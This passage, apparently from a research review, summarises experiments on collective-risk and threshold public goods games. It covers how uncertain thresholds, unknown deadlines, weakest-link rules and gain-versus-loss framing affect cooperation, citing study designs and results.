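### When even the odds are unknown

In Barrett and Dannenberg's games, players knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely. In *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (2014), Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues withheld that information from some players. Their game was similar to the Milinski team's, except that players whose group fell short were certain to lose 90 percent of their remaining money.

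Ten groups knew the threshold was €120. Ten others knew it would be one of 13 equally likely values between €0 and €240. For the last ten, a randomly chosen participant distributed 52 balls among the 13 values however she liked, without knowing what the balls were for, and a volunteer later drew one to set the threshold. The players knew the procedure but not how she had distributed the balls.

Groups contributed an average of €121 when they knew the threshold, €101 when they knew only the odds, and €83 when they knew neither. All ten groups that knew the threshold gave at least €120, compared with two of those that knew only the odds and none of those that knew neither.

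That comparison makes the groups with known odds look worse than they were. Their best plan was to give €100, because the more they had already contributed, the less money they had left to protect. On average they gave very close to that, and far more than the €40 or less that purely selfish players would have given. But even the best plan left them with a 54 percent chance of loss. It was worth about €12 to each player on average, compared with €20 for the best plan when the threshold was known.

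The evidence that unknown odds do additional harm is weaker. The difference between groups with known and unknown odds is not statistically significant in a regression that controls for proposals and first-round contributions.

Among groups with unknown odds, first-round contributions predicted later contributions better than the average proposal did, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.24. The least generous of these groups gave €6 in the first round and €26 in all, and the most generous gave €14 and €118. Generous groups may simply have contained more generous people, but players also reported reacting to one another. Forty percent of those facing unknown odds said they had given less than planned because others gave little, compared with 3 percent of those who knew the threshold.

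### When the deadline is unknown

Uncertainty about timing has a different effect, because players still know how much is enough. In *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization*, Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020) kept the Milinski team's 90 percent risk and target of 120 but varied what players knew about the length of the game. Twelve groups knew it would last ten rounds. For 14 groups, the game had a one-in-three chance of ending after each round from the eighth onwards. For 15 groups, it had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round from the sixth onwards. The average length was ten rounds in every condition.

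Players who did not know the deadline gave earlier, since anyone who waited might not get another chance. More than 65 percent of groups with a known deadline succeeded, and groups with mild uncertainty did about as well. Groups succeeded less often when the game could end after six rounds. To be safe by then, a group would have had to give 20 of a possible 24 units per round, even though it would probably have more time.

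An unknown deadline also made contributions more unequal. Fewer players gave exactly half of their money, and more gave either less or more than half. In successful groups with an unknown deadline, players tended to give more after the others had given more, whereas with a fixed deadline their contributions depended little on what the others had just done. Seeing early contributions may therefore matter more when the deadline is unknown.

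### When the lowest contributor decides

Some dangers depend on the least careful participant. One airport with poor security can let a hijacker through, however careful the others are. In *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, Carlsson and colleagues (2024) compared this "weakest-link" rule with the usual rule of adding up contributions. They had 580 students in Vienna play a game modelled on Barrett and Dannenberg's, again in groups of ten. The usual rule required the group's total to reach the threshold, while the weakest-link rule required every member to give at least one tenth of the threshold.

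| Group threshold (tokens) | Average chance of success, contributions added up | Average chance of success, lowest contributor decides |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 60 percent | 90 percent |
| 140 to 160 | 74 percent | 46 percent |
| 100 to 200 | 50 percent | 15 percent |

The weakest-link rule worked very well when players knew the threshold but badly when they didn't, even though they still had good reason to contribute. If everyone gives 15 tokens and the threshold per person lies between 10 and 20, a player who drops to 14 saves €0.50 but loses about €1.40 on average. However, generous players cannot make up for someone who gives too little. Only 5 percent of players gave nothing when the range was wide, but at that rate a random group of ten has a 40 percent chance of including at least one such player.

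When contributions were added up, uncertainty had no significant effect, contrary to Barrett and Dannenberg's results. Prices explain part of the disagreement. An expensive token cost only €0.50 in Vienna, half as much as in Magdeburg, which raises the maximum width of the range at which the theory predicts cooperation from 15.8 to about 33. The range of 140 to 160 is only 20 wide, so the good results there agree with the theory.

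A range of 100 to 200 is still much too wide, and there the results do conflict. Groups in Vienna had an average 50 percent chance of success, compared with less than 1 percent in the corresponding condition in Magdeburg. Carlsson and colleagues point out that their players largely kept their pledges, and that players in Magdeburg had five practice rounds in which they could have learned that others broke theirs. The lower price in Vienna may also have helped, because a selfish player lost only €0.30 on each expensive token instead of €0.80. With ten groups per condition, the Vienna experiment could have missed a moderate harmful effect, but it shows that a wide range does not always make cooperation collapse.

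### What this means for warnings

People warned that a catastrophe would be terrible have a reason to act, but they may still not know how much action is enough. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, compared their earlier results with a version of the game that had no catastrophe, only the small return on each chip. Groups gave 49 chips on average in that version, 77 when a catastrophe had an unknown threshold, and 151 when it had a known one. Adding a catastrophe with an unknown threshold raised contributions by more than half, yet nine of the ten groups facing it had no chance of averting the loss. Because these conditions differed in their payoffs, the comparison shows the effect of a real threat and only suggests what a message about one might do.

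In theory, a large enough loss can make up for not knowing the threshold. The incentive to contribute depends on the loss divided by the width of the range of possible thresholds, so doubling the loss does as much as halving the range. But in Barrett and Dannenberg's widest range, the loss would have had to rise from €15 to €95 before a selfish player had reason to give her last expensive chip. In *Threshold uncertainty in discrete public good games*, McBride (2010) describes a related prediction that more uncertainty about the threshold raises contributions when the shared good is valuable enough and lowers them otherwise. Kotani and colleagues, who also compared gain and loss framing, found the most cooperation at an intermediate level of uncertainty.

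Stressing the severity of an extreme catastrophe, then, could be worthwhile even if nobody knows where the danger begins, as with AI. People would still have to agree on a target and trust one another to meet it. The weakest-link groups in Vienna often failed even though each member had good reason to contribute.

Naming a target does not solve the problem if people know the real threshold is uncertain. In the 2009 Copenhagen Accord, governments recognised a limit of 2°C of warming but pledged cuts that were too small to meet it, much as players in Magdeburg proposed high totals and then paid less. Governments had many other reasons to hold back, so the resemblance is only suggestive. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing the payoffs instead, as the Montreal Protocol did when it restricted trade with countries that refused to help protect the ozone layer. If enough other countries join,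 a country that would lose more from such restrictions than it would gain from free riding has a reason to join too, even if nobody knows exactly where the threshold is.

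## Do people cooperate less when an ordinary public goods game is about avoiding harm?

Nearly all the groups described so far played to avert a loss, so there was no gain version to compare them with. Researchers have made that comparison many times in the simpler linear public goods game, where each player always earns the most by giving nothing. In several well-known experiments, people cooperated less when the instructions stressed harm, but in others they cooperated equally or more. Games in which players actually lose money have also produced conflicting results.

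### The same payoffs, described as help or as harm

*Warm-Glow versus Cold-Prickle* (Andreoni 1994, published in a journal in 1995) reports the best-known of these experiments. Eighty economics students played ten rounds in groups of five, with new groups each round. Each student had 60 tokens per round and earned one cent for each token they kept. Each token given to the group earned half a cent for each of the five members.

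Half of the students read that giving tokens would benefit everyone in the group. The other half read that each token a player kept would reduce the earnings of every other player by half a cent. To make the payoffs equal, these students also received 120 cents automatically in each round, which is what a player would earn from the other four if they gave everything. A player who keeps x tokens and gives g therefore earns, in the two versions,

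x + ½g + ½ × (tokens the other four give)

x + ½g − ½ × (tokens the other four keep) + 120

Suppose a player keeps 40 tokens and gives 20, while the other four each keep 30 and give 30. In the first version she earns 40 + 10 + 60 = 110 cents. In the second she earns 40 + 10 − 60 + 120, which is also 110.

Students who read about harm gave about half as much.

| | Giving helps others | Keeping harms others |
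|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens given, first round | 47.5 percent | 27.8 percent |
| Share of tokens given, last round | 20.9 percent | 1.0 percent |
| Share of tokens given, all rounds | 33.6 percent | 16.2 percent |
| Decisions to give nothing, all rounds | 34.5 percent | 63.5 percent |

The first round gives the cleanest comparison because the students had not yet influenced one another. A first-round gap that large would occur only about 3 percent of the time if the wording had no effect. Confusion about the payoffs probably doesn't explain the gap, since all but one of the students could say afterwards which choices would have earned them the most.

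If people cared only about how much others earned, the two versions should have produced the same choices. Andreoni concluded that people enjoy doing good, which he called a "warm glow", more than they dislike doing harm, which he called a "cold prickle". But he observed contributions, not feelings, so these terms describe the result more than they explain it. For a contributed token, the harm instructions also listed only the half cent returned to its owner, next to the full cent from keeping it, which may have made contributing look like a poor investment. The wording may also have changed what players expected from one another.

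Andreoni's harm wording also differs from a typical warning about catastrophe, which describes how everyone will suffer if the group fails. Andreoni's players instead read that they would hurt one another by keeping tokens.

Similar games have produced the same result. Isaksen, Brekke and Richter (2019), in *Positive framing does not solve the tragedy of the commons*, repeated the comparison in Oslo with groups of four that stayed together for ten rounds. Players gave 46 percent of their tokens when the instructions stressed benefits to others and 26 percent when they stressed harm.

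*Frames and Games*, a preliminary paper by Brandts and Schwieren (2004), used a different design, in which 144 students in Barcelona made ten decisions with varying group sizes and returns. Average contributions were similar under Andreoni's harm wording and two milder wordings, but Andreoni's wording led more students to give nothing and more to give everything. Harm wording may therefore lead some people to give less and others to give more, which a comparison of averages would miss.

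### Giving, taking and maintaining

Andreoni's students divided tokens between two accounts in both versions, and only the described effect on others changed. Other experimenters change the action itself, so that players either give to a shared pool or take from one. Cartwright (2016), in *A comment on framing effects in linear public good games*, argues that researchers have blurred these two changes, which makes the evidence harder to understand. In the supplementary information, he counts a frame as positive if the instructions focus on tokens moved to the group account or left there, and as negative if they focus on tokens moved to a private account or withdrawn. A taking game can therefore have a positive or negative frame, depending on whether the instructions focus on what players leave or what they remove.

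Cox (2015), in *Decomposing the effects of negative framing in linear public goods games*, separately varied whether players contributed to the group or took from it, and whether the instructions described gains or losses. Cooperation fell when players took instead of contributing, more so among men than women, but it did not fall when the instructions described losses. This comes closer than Andreoni's experiment to testing loss framing itself, and it suggests that some "negative" frames reduce cooperation because players take from the group.

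*Framing and free riding* (Cubitt, Drouvelis and Gächter, 2010) tested whether people resent a taker more than someone who fails to give. Participants played a linear game once, and the researchers recorded their emotions and how much they punished one another. For the same pattern of contributions, neither emotions nor punishment depended on whether the game involved giving or taking.

In *Reciprocity and the Tragedies of Maintaining and Providing the Commons*, Gächter, Kölle and Quercia (2017) made a closely related comparison between creating a shared good and preserving an existing one. Four players either held 20 tokens each and could contribute them to an empty pool, or started with a pool of 80 tokens from which each could withdraw up to 20. In both versions, each player earned 32 if all the tokens ended up in the pool and 20 if none did.

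The researchers found that people cooperated less when they had to maintain a shared pool than when they had to provide it. Among 288 people who played once, the pool ended with an average of 23.8 tokens (30 percent of the maximum) when players had to maintain it and 32.6 tokens (41 percent) when they had to provide it. Nearly a quarter of the maintained pools ended with less than a tenth of the tokens, while none of the provided pools did. This is the opposite of what status quo bias would suggest, since people often stick with what they have, which should make an existing good easier to keep than a new one is to create.

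Another 416 people played for 27 rounds. When groups changed every round, cooperation almost disappeared in both versions. When groups stayed together, the pool held an average of 10.6 tokens in the version where players maintained the good and 16.9 in the version where they provided it. Keeping groups together therefore increased cooperation much more when the task was to provide the good.

To find out why, Gächter and colleagues asked participants how much they would give or withdraw for each average amount the others might choose, and paid them according to their answers. In the provision game, 64 percent were conditional cooperators, meaning that they gave more if others gave more. In the maintenance game, only 42 percent were conditional cooperators, and free riders were more common (28 percent, compared with 17 percent). They suggest that people see a contribution as more generous than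 a decision not to withdraw, and so feel a stronger urge to return it. They list limiting carbon dioxide emissions as a maintenance problem. Slowing AI development would be similar, since it also requires people to refrain from something, and others may not see this as a favour to be repaid.

In a fourth experiment, with 172 participants, the gap closed when players could pay one unit to take three from another member of their group. The maintained pools averaged 43.1 tokens and the provided pools 44.1. Players punished low cooperation more heavily in the maintenance game, and those they punished reacted more strongly. Cubitt and colleagues found a different result, perhaps because their players met only once, but neither experiment tested that explanation.

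### How much do the results vary?

Even if maintaining a good is generally harder, a single experiment can easily fail to show it. Gächter and colleagues simulated 1,000 experiments by drawing at random from the attitudes and beliefs they had measured. Cooperation was lower in the maintenance game in 70 percent of them, and equal or higher in the other 30 percent.

Experimental results also vary. In a 1986 study cited by Brandts and Schwieren, participants left more in a shared resource when they could take from it than they contributed to a public good. *Cooperating Over Losses and Competing Over Gains* (Ispano and Schwardmann, 2017) also describes the evidence on giving and taking as mixed, and cites a large experiment by Fosgaard and colleagues in which players cooperated more in the taking version.

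Researchers have found similar variation when they change only the name of a game. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) lists 11 such experiments, most of which compared a friendly name, such as "Community Game", with a competitive or neutral one. Cooperation was higher under the friendlier name in eight, but the difference was statistically significant in only two. One of these, a two-player game with 448 participants, found a gap of 18.5 percentage points. In a four-player public goods game with 528 participants, contributions were 8.7 points higher when the game was about "teamwork" instead of "paying taxes", a difference that narrowly missed significance. In the paper's own experiment, with 188 participants, the name mattered when people played ten rounds but not when they played once.

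Names like these don't refer to gains or losses, but the list is a useful guide to how much wording can matter in social dilemmas. It suggests that a large effect in one two-player experiment may shrink or disappear in a larger group.

### When others' cooperation makes yours less valuable

In a linear game, a contributed token has the same value whatever the others do. In many real dilemmas, cooperation by others makes a person's own cooperation less necessary, or makes free riding more profitable. For example, if most fishing fleets hold back, a fleet that doesn't will catch more. Economists call such choices strategic substitutes.

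Isaksen and colleagues tested whether Andreoni's result extends to these situations. In a non-linear public goods game, each extra token benefited the group less as total contributions rose. In a common-pool game, players shared a resource and earned more from exploiting it when others exploited it less. In the table, a cooperation score of zero is what selfish players would do in equilibrium, and 100 is what would be best for the group. A negative score means players cooperated less than selfish players would.

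| Game | Groups | Benefits stressed | Harm stressed | Difference in points, with approximate 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear public good | 27 | 46 | 26 | −20 (−34 to −7) |
| Non-linear public good | 12 | 21 | 18 | −3 (−30 to 24) |
| Common pool | 39 | −3 | −13 | −10 (−23 to 3) |

Isaksen and colleagues conclude that positive wording does little to help cooperation when choices are strategic substitutes, meaning that the reward for free riding grows as others give more. They argue that people who want to match others' kindness may coordinate on a high level of giving in a linear game, but that this growing reward leads them to give less in the other games.

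The evidence for this conclusion is weak. With only 12 groups, the non-linear experiment could have missed an effect as large as the one in the linear game. In the common-pool game, the difference was significant in one statistical test but not in another, and it appeared only after the first three rounds. The differences between the three estimates are also small relative to their uncertainty, so the wording might have had the same effect in every game. Willinger and Ziegelmeyer found a framing effect in a different non-linear game in 1999, but in that game the group still did best if everyone gave everything, and others' contributions did not reduce a player's incentive to give.

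The common-pool result shows that good wording is not enough to make people cooperate. Players cooperated no more than selfish players would be expected to, even when the instructions stressed how restraint would benefit others.

### Less cooperation over losses in the prisoner's dilemma

In all these experiments, players who read about harm or taking could still earn as much as those who read about helping or giving. In a loss domain, the experimenter deducts money that players already hold. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2021) tested how such losses affect cooperation in *Differences in cooperation between social dilemmas of gain and loss*. They used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

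Sun and colleagues illustrate their two versions with players who start with three tokens each.

| Choices | Gain version | Loss version |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | Each wins 2 | Each loses 1 |
| Both defect | Each wins 1 | Each loses 2 |
| One defects, one cooperates | Defector wins 3, cooperator wins 0 | Defector loses 0, cooperator loses 3 |

Defecting is worth one extra token in every case, so the incentives are the same. In the actual experiments, participants in China played online for real money. The researchers added winnings to a ¥40 fee or subtracted losses from it.

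In the first study, 237 people played both versions. They cooperated 49.7 percent of the time in the gain version and 35.7 percent in the loss version. The gap may have arisen because people compared the two versions, so in a second study 264 people each played only one. The gap was almost the same, with 58.3 percent cooperating in the gain version and 43.9 percent in the loss version. This is a small effect by the usual standards (a correlation of 0.14), and the true gap could plausibly be from about 3 to 26 percentage points.

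A third study, with 237 people, again found less cooperation over losses than over gains. When losses were at stake, participants also divided money with a partner more selfishly and expected more defection from the partner in the game. How loss-averse each participant was made no detectable difference to the effect.

The players facing losses also ended up with less. In the illustration, players start with three tokens in both versions, and mutual cooperation leaves each with five in the gain version and two in the loss version. Sun and colleagues designed the games this way to compare good circumstances with bad ones, rather than two descriptions of the same outcome. The result therefore doesn't show that loss wording reduces cooperation when earnings are equal.

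However, lower earnings alone may not explain the result. The first study also varied the size of the payoffs in steps of ¥10, and cooperation when gains were at stake stayed between 46 and 50 percent. If people cooperated less simply because they stood to earn less, cooperation should have risen with the payoffs.

### More cooperation over losses in the traveler's dilemma

Ispano and Schwardmann found the opposite in another two-player game, the traveler's dilemma. Each player claimed between €3 and €8, and both received the lower of the two claims. The player who claimed less also received a €3 reward, while the other paid a €3 penalty.

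If both claim €8, both receive €8. But a player who claims €7.90 instead gets €10.90 and leaves the other with €4.90. Each therefore wants to claim slightly less than the other, and this reasoning leads two selfish players down to €3. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, the best claim depends on what the other player claims. It is €7.90 against €8, for example, and €5.90 against €6. Ispano and Schwardmann treat higher claims as more cooperative because they can leave both players better off.

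In the loss version, students received €11 in cash at the start and made claims between −€8 and −€3, then paid back what they lost. Students in the gain version received no cash in advance. A given pair of choices led to the same final earnings in both versions.

By the fifth round of the first experiment, the average claim was equivalent to €4.96 in the loss version and €3.51 in the gain version, making it 41 percent higher in the loss version. Claims could range from €3 to €8, with €8 representing full cooperation. The average was 39 percent of the way up that range in the loss version and 10 percent in the gain version. The experiment was small, with 32 students in the loss version and 34 in the gain version.

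A second experiment, with 78 students, found a smaller difference that disappeared by the last two of ten rounds, as cooperation in both versions approached the minimum. Loss framing may therefore matter more when people are new to a situation and unsure how others will behave.

Greater generosity does not seem to explain the higher claims. When Ispano and Schwardmann asked players to divide €8, or a loss of €8, with someone else, they treated the other person about equally well in both versions. But players were more willing to take risks over losses, and they understood the loss version of the game less well. They answered an average of 4.2 of eight quiz questions correctly, compared with 5.9 for the gain version. Players who took more risks or scored lower on the quiz also tended to make higher claims. So some of the extra cooperation may have come from mistakes, which would help explain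 why it faded with practice.

### Why the two results might conflict

The most obvious difference is in earnings. Ispano and Schwardmann gave loss players extra cash to equalise final earnings, while Sun and colleagues did not. According to Sun and colleagues, a 2010 prisoner's dilemma study by De Heus and colleagues used a similar payment and found no difference in cooperation between gains and losses. This suggests that lower earnings, or the sense of being worse off, contributed to Sun and colleagues' result. It does not explain why cooperation rose in the traveler's dilemma.

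That could be due to the game itself. In a prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, so her attitude to risk shouldn't matter. In the traveler's dilemma, a player who claims more is betting that the other player will also claim a lot, and people who take more risks over losses will be more willing to make that bet. Some people want to cooperate if their partner does too, and for them a prisoner's dilemma is also a gamble. Ispano and Schwardmann cite a 1997 study in which players of this kind did cooperate more over losses.

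Ispano and Schwardmann tested part of this explanation by cutting the reward and penalty from €3 to €0.50, which made a high claim much less risky. Claims rose in both versions, and players then cooperated slightly more over gains than over losses. So changing only the size of the reward and penalty can reverse the direction of the effect in the same game.

The way the researchers matched players is a less likely explanation. Players in the traveler's dilemma met a new partner every round and could learn from the results, whereas those in Sun's second study made a single decision. But players in the traveler's dilemma already made higher claims over losses in the first round, before they had any results to learn from.

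The reference point may also matter. Cash in hand probably felt more like the students' own money than a fee Sun's participants would receive after an online experiment, so the students may have felt their losses more keenly. Neither team compared the two forms of payment. The participants also differed, since one team recruited French students and the other Chinese internet users, and neither team ran both games with the same people.

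If losses affect cooperation by making people more willing to take risks, they should reduce it in games where defecting is the gamble. De Heus and colleagues found that players cooperated less over losses in the game of chicken, where defecting gives the best outcome if the other player gives way but the worst if both defect. In a collective-risk dilemma, either choice can be a gamble, because contributing is risky when others may not contribute, and refusing is risky for a player whose contribution could decide whether the group reaches its target.

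## Does a loss frame help or hurt when the group must reach a threshold?

In threshold games, groups have usually cooperated less, or about as much, when the instructions described a bad outcome to prevent instead of a good one to achieve. The main exception is an experiment in which students contributed far more to avoid a loss than to achieve a gain when every member of the group had to take part. Threshold games resemble a shared catastrophe more closely than linear public goods games do, because one person's contribution can decide whether the group succeeds.

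Researchers have meant different things by a loss, though. Players took money from the group in some experiments and had to stay within a limit in one. They could lose money they already held in only a few.

### Groups that stay together

In 1998, Sonnemans, Schram and Offerman published the first comparison of the two frames in a threshold game. Their players stayed in the same groups of five for 20 rounds, and a group succeeded if at least three members cooperated. In the gain version, each player chose whether to pay 60 cents. Everyone in the group received 245 cents if at least three paid, and 60 cents if fewer did. In the loss version, each player chose whether to take 60 cents. Everyone received 185 cents if at most two took the money, and nothing if three or more did. *Further investigations of framing effects on cooperative choices* (Kotani, Managi and Tanaka, 2008) used the same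 payoffs.

| Player's choice | Earnings if the group succeeds | Earnings if the group fails |
|---|---|---|
| Pays 60 cents (gain version) or takes nothing (loss version) | 185 | 0 |
| Pays nothing (gain version) or takes 60 cents (loss version) | 245 | 60 |

Earnings were identical in both versions, and players in the loss version could not lose money they already held. They instead read about taking money for themselves, and the group's payment disappeared if too many did.

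*Impulse balance and framing effects in threshold public good games* (Cartwright, Stepanova and Xue, 2019) reports that players in Sonnemans's experiment cooperated 51.5 percent of the time in the gain version and 39.9 percent in the loss version. Groups in the two versions were about equally successful at first, but success then declined only in the loss version.

Cartwright, Stepanova and Xue ran a similar experiment with 60 people in the UK and 120 in China. Groups of five again needed three cooperators for every member to earn a prize, which was either 13 or 31 tokens. In the gain version, each member could give six tokens to the group or keep them. In the loss version, each could withdraw six tokens from the group or leave them there. Players spent 20 rounds in one group with one prize, then 20 rounds in a new group with the other.

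| Groups | Prize | Success rate, gain version | Success rate, loss version |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 13 | 63.3 percent | 42.5 percent |
| UK | 31 | 83.3 percent | 63.3 percent |
| China | 13 | 65.4 percent | 42.1 percent |
| China | 31 | 94.2 percent | 87.5 percent |
| All | 13 | 64.7 percent | 42.2 percent |
| All | 31 | 90.6 percent | 79.4 percent |

Groups succeeded more often in the gain version in both countries. The overall gap was 22.5 points with the small prize and 11.2 with the large one, so Cartwright and colleagues conclude that the frame matters less when success pays more. But the gap shrank only because the Chinese groups succeeded so often with the large prize that the gain version could add little. In the UK, the gap was about 20 points with either prize.

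These estimates are rough because each version had only 18 groups. When the researchers compared group averages, the gap in success was marginally significant with the small prize and not significant with the large one. But when they ran a regression on every individual choice, they found significantly less cooperation in the loss version at both prize sizes.

When a group fell one cooperator short of the threshold, a player who had refused to cooperate was about 34 percent likely to cooperate in the next round in the gain version, but only 18 percent likely in the loss version. Over 20 rounds, this difference could help explain why success rates diverged between the two versions.

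A third experiment, by Bougherara, Denant-Boemont and Masclet, let players contribute any amount instead of all or nothing. Cartwright and colleagues report that players contributed more when creating a shared good than when maintaining one, and that the gap again emerged mostly over time. In *The Announcement Effect*, a University of Cape Town master's thesis, Child (2015) adds that the frame seemed to matter most when the threshold was high.

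Cartwright and colleagues suggest applying their result to computer security at work. They expect employees to take more care if told that checking unusual payment requests keeps the company safe than if warned that careless clicks could damage its systems. But they tested neither message, and employees, unlike players in the game, would not know the exact payoffs.

### A gap in a single decision

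A loss version can also reduce cooperation when players cannot react to one another. In *Coordinating on good and bad outcomes in threshold games*, villagers in Cambodia made one decision in groups of three and did not learn the result until the end of the session. The analysis covers 276 people, most of them farmers, from 21 villages.

Each player received six notes of 1,000 riel, worth about 25 US cents each, and divided them between a green envelope for the group and a white envelope for herself. If the group put at least nine of its 18 notes into the green envelopes, each member received another 6,000 riel. If it put in fewer, the members received no bonus and lost what they had contributed.

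In the gain version, players heard that they would receive the bonus if the green envelopes held 9,000 riel or more, and in the loss version, if the white envelopes held 9,000 riel or less. The two rules were equivalent because each group had 18,000 riel in total.

Players contributed 3.41 notes on average in the gain version and 2.91 in the loss version. An equal share of the target was three notes per player, so the average was slightly above what the group needed in the gain version and slightly below it in the loss version. In the gain version, 79.7 percent of players were in groups that reached the target, compared with 57.3 percent in the loss version.

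Players in both versions heard that the group fund would pay each of them either 6,000 riel or nothing, and neither set of instructions mentioned a loss. The versions differed in whether players had to reach a target with shared money or stay below a limit with private money. The researchers compare the first task to maintaining an irrigation system and the second to restraining fishing so that a fish stock doesn't collapse. Their result is therefore evidence about limits on private behaviour more than about the word "loss".

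Confusion could also explain some of the gap. All the players had already played an ordinary public goods game, which may have made the gain version easier to follow. Of the 276 players, 63 got at least one control question wrong, although such mistakes were about equally common in the two versions.

### When everyone must contribute

Iturbe-Ormaetxe and colleagues found the strongest evidence for a loss frame. Their 144 students in Alicante played in groups of three that changed every round. Success was worth 50 pesetas to each member, and contributing cost each student a random amount of up to 55 pesetas, which the others could not see. The number of contributors needed also varied from round to round.

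| Contributors needed | Contribution rate, gain version | Contribution rate, loss version | Success rate, gain version | Success rate, loss version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 36 percent | 28 percent | 74 percent | 63 percent |
| 2 of 3 | 39 percent | 46 percent | 35 percent | 44 percent |
| 3 of 3 | 31 percent | 58 percent | 4 percent | 21 percent |

When one contributor was enough, students gave more in the gain version. Much of the extra giving was unnecessary, because exactly one member contributed in about half of the groups in both versions. When the group needed two or three contributors, students gave more in the loss version. The gap was 27 points when everyone had to contribute, the largest difference in contribution rates in any of these experiments.

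Even then, about four in five groups failed. Unanimity was difficult because one member with a high cost could make the whole group fail. A high cost discouraged students in both versions, but less in the loss version.

Iturbe-Ormaetxe and colleagues (2011) concluded that a loss frame raises contributions when the threshold is high, while a gain frame raises them when it is low. In an earlier working paper, they recommended describing the task as preventing something bad if success requires everyone to contribute.

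However, their two versions also differed in how they treated the cost of contributing. In the gain version, students could win the 50 pesetas, and those who contributed paid the cost out of their own money. In the loss version, they could lose the 50 pesetas, and those who did not contribute gained an amount equal to the cost. The loss version therefore turned the cost of contributing from a loss into a forgone gain, which may have made contributing less painful.

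The same choices also earned students about 22 pesetas less per round on average in the loss version, although they began each version with 1,000 pesetas. This makes it a loss domain, with real deductions from money the students already held. Every student played 24 rounds of each version and may have compared them. Half of the sessions began with each version, so the order alone cannot explain the results.

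In *Experimental investigations of binary threshold public good games*, Spiller and Bolle (2017) found no such advantage for the loss version when everyone had to cooperate. They tested both versions with groups of four that changed every round. In the gain version, contributing cost a player 4 or 8 lab dollars, and success paid her 10 or 20. In the loss version, a player earned 4 or 8 lab dollars by taking an action, but lost 10 or 20 if too many members of her group took it. Spiller and Bolle give carbon dioxide emissions as an example of this kind of problem.

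To compare the two versions, the table counts a player in the loss version as cooperating when she did not take the harmful action.

| Cooperators needed | Cooperation rate, gain version | Cooperation rate, loss version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 36 percent | 33 percent |
| 2 of 4 | 53 percent | 47 percent |
| 3 of 4 | 62 percent | 59 percent |
| 4 of 4 | 78 percent | 72 percent |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Cooperation in the loss version also rose slightly over the session, whereas in Sonnemans's fixed groups it declined.

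So a loss frame is not always more effective when everyone must cooperate. Several differences between the two experiments could explain their conflicting results. Spiller and Bolle's players knew that cooperating always cost 40 percent of what success was worth, so unanimity was a realistic goal, and 78 percent of them cooperated when unanimity was necessary. In Alicante, a student could not tell whether the others had drawn costs that made contributing worthwhile. Spiller and Bolle's players also saw only one of the two versions.

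### Opposite reactions that cancel out

Kotani and colleagues used Sonnemans's payoffs with 80 students in Yokohama but changed the groups after each of ten rounds, because players in the original experiment might have cooperated to influence what the same people did later. The students cooperated 38.6 percent of the time in the gain version and 35.5 percent in the loss version, a difference that was not statistically significant.

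The experiment could easily have missed a framing effect as large as the 12 points in the original, because each version had only 40 students and their choices could influence one another. The game was also shorter and the groups changed, so any small difference had less opportunity to grow.

Differences in how much the students cared about other people's earnings may have hidden a larger effect. A test before the game classed some students as "individualistic", meaning they mainly wanted to do well for themselves, and others as "cooperative", meaning they wanted both themselves and others to do well. Individualistic students cooperated 38.0 percent of the time in the gain version and 27.3 percent in the loss version. Cooperative students showed the opposite pattern, with 38.9 percent in the gain version and 55.5 percent in the loss version.

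Only 19 students were cooperative, ten in one version and nine in the other, so their result could easily be due to chance. *Cooperative choice and its framing effect under threshold uncertainty* (Kotani, Tanaka and Managi, 2011) reports a larger experiment with 320 students. In some conditions, players did not know exactly how many cooperators their group needed.

| Number of cooperators needed | Cooperation rate, gain version | Cooperation rate, loss version |
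|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39.5 percent | 35.5 percent |
| 2 or 3 | 41.7 percent | 41.0 percent |
| 2, 3 or 4 | 46.5 percent | 43.2 percent |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 | 34.2 percent | 27.5 percent |

The overall gap was small and not significant at any level of uncertainty. The results with a known threshold closely match those from 2008 and probably come from the same sessions, so they do not count as a separate replication.

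The two types of student again reacted in opposite ways in three of the four conditions. In the third condition, where the group needed two, three or four cooperators, both patterns reversed, and cooperative students cooperated less in the loss version. Each condition had only seven to 12 cooperative students, so this larger experiment still provides only weak evidence about them.

Cartwright and colleagues asked players after the game how important it was that the outcome was fair to everyone. Players who cared more about fairness cooperated more, and this relationship was stronger in the loss version in both the UK and China. A loss frame may therefore make people's behaviour depend more on how much they care about others. If so, its average effect would depend on who is in the group.

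### Comparing the experiments

| Experiment | Group size | Cooperation needed | Group members | What players did in the loss version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnemans and colleagues | 5 | 3 members | Fixed | Took money or left it | More cooperation in the gain version |
| Cartwright and colleagues | 5 | 3 members | Fixed for 20 rounds | Withdrew tokens or left them | More success in the gain version |
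| *Coordinating on good and bad outcomes in threshold games* | 3 | 9 of 18 notes | One decision | Kept private money within a limit | More success in the gain version |
| Iturbe-Ormaetxe and colleagues | 3 | 1 member | Changing | Contributed to avoid a deduction | More contributions in the gain version |
| Iturbe-Ormaetxe and colleagues | 3 | 2 or 3 members | Changing | Contributed to avoid a deduction | More contributions in the loss version |
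| Spiller and Bolle | 4 | 1, 2, 3 or 4 members | Changing | Took a profitable action or refrained | No significant difference |
| Kotani and colleagues | 5 | 3 members, or an uncertain number | Changing | Took money or left it | No significant difference |

Both experiments with fixed groups favour the gain version, while the results with changing groups are mixed. Players in a fixed group can respond to what the same people did before, so a small difference has time to grow. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the Cambodian players decided only once and the gap between the versions was still large.

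The type of loss version also seems to matter. In most of these experiments, the instructions for the loss version focused on what players took, did or kept for themselves. In both versions of Iturbe-Ormaetxe's experiment, students instead chose whether to contribute, and in the loss version their contributions protected something they already had. Child suggests this may explain why Iturbe-Ormaetxe's result differs from those of Sonnemans and Bougherara. But it cannot explain why the same students contributed less in the loss version when one contributor was enough.

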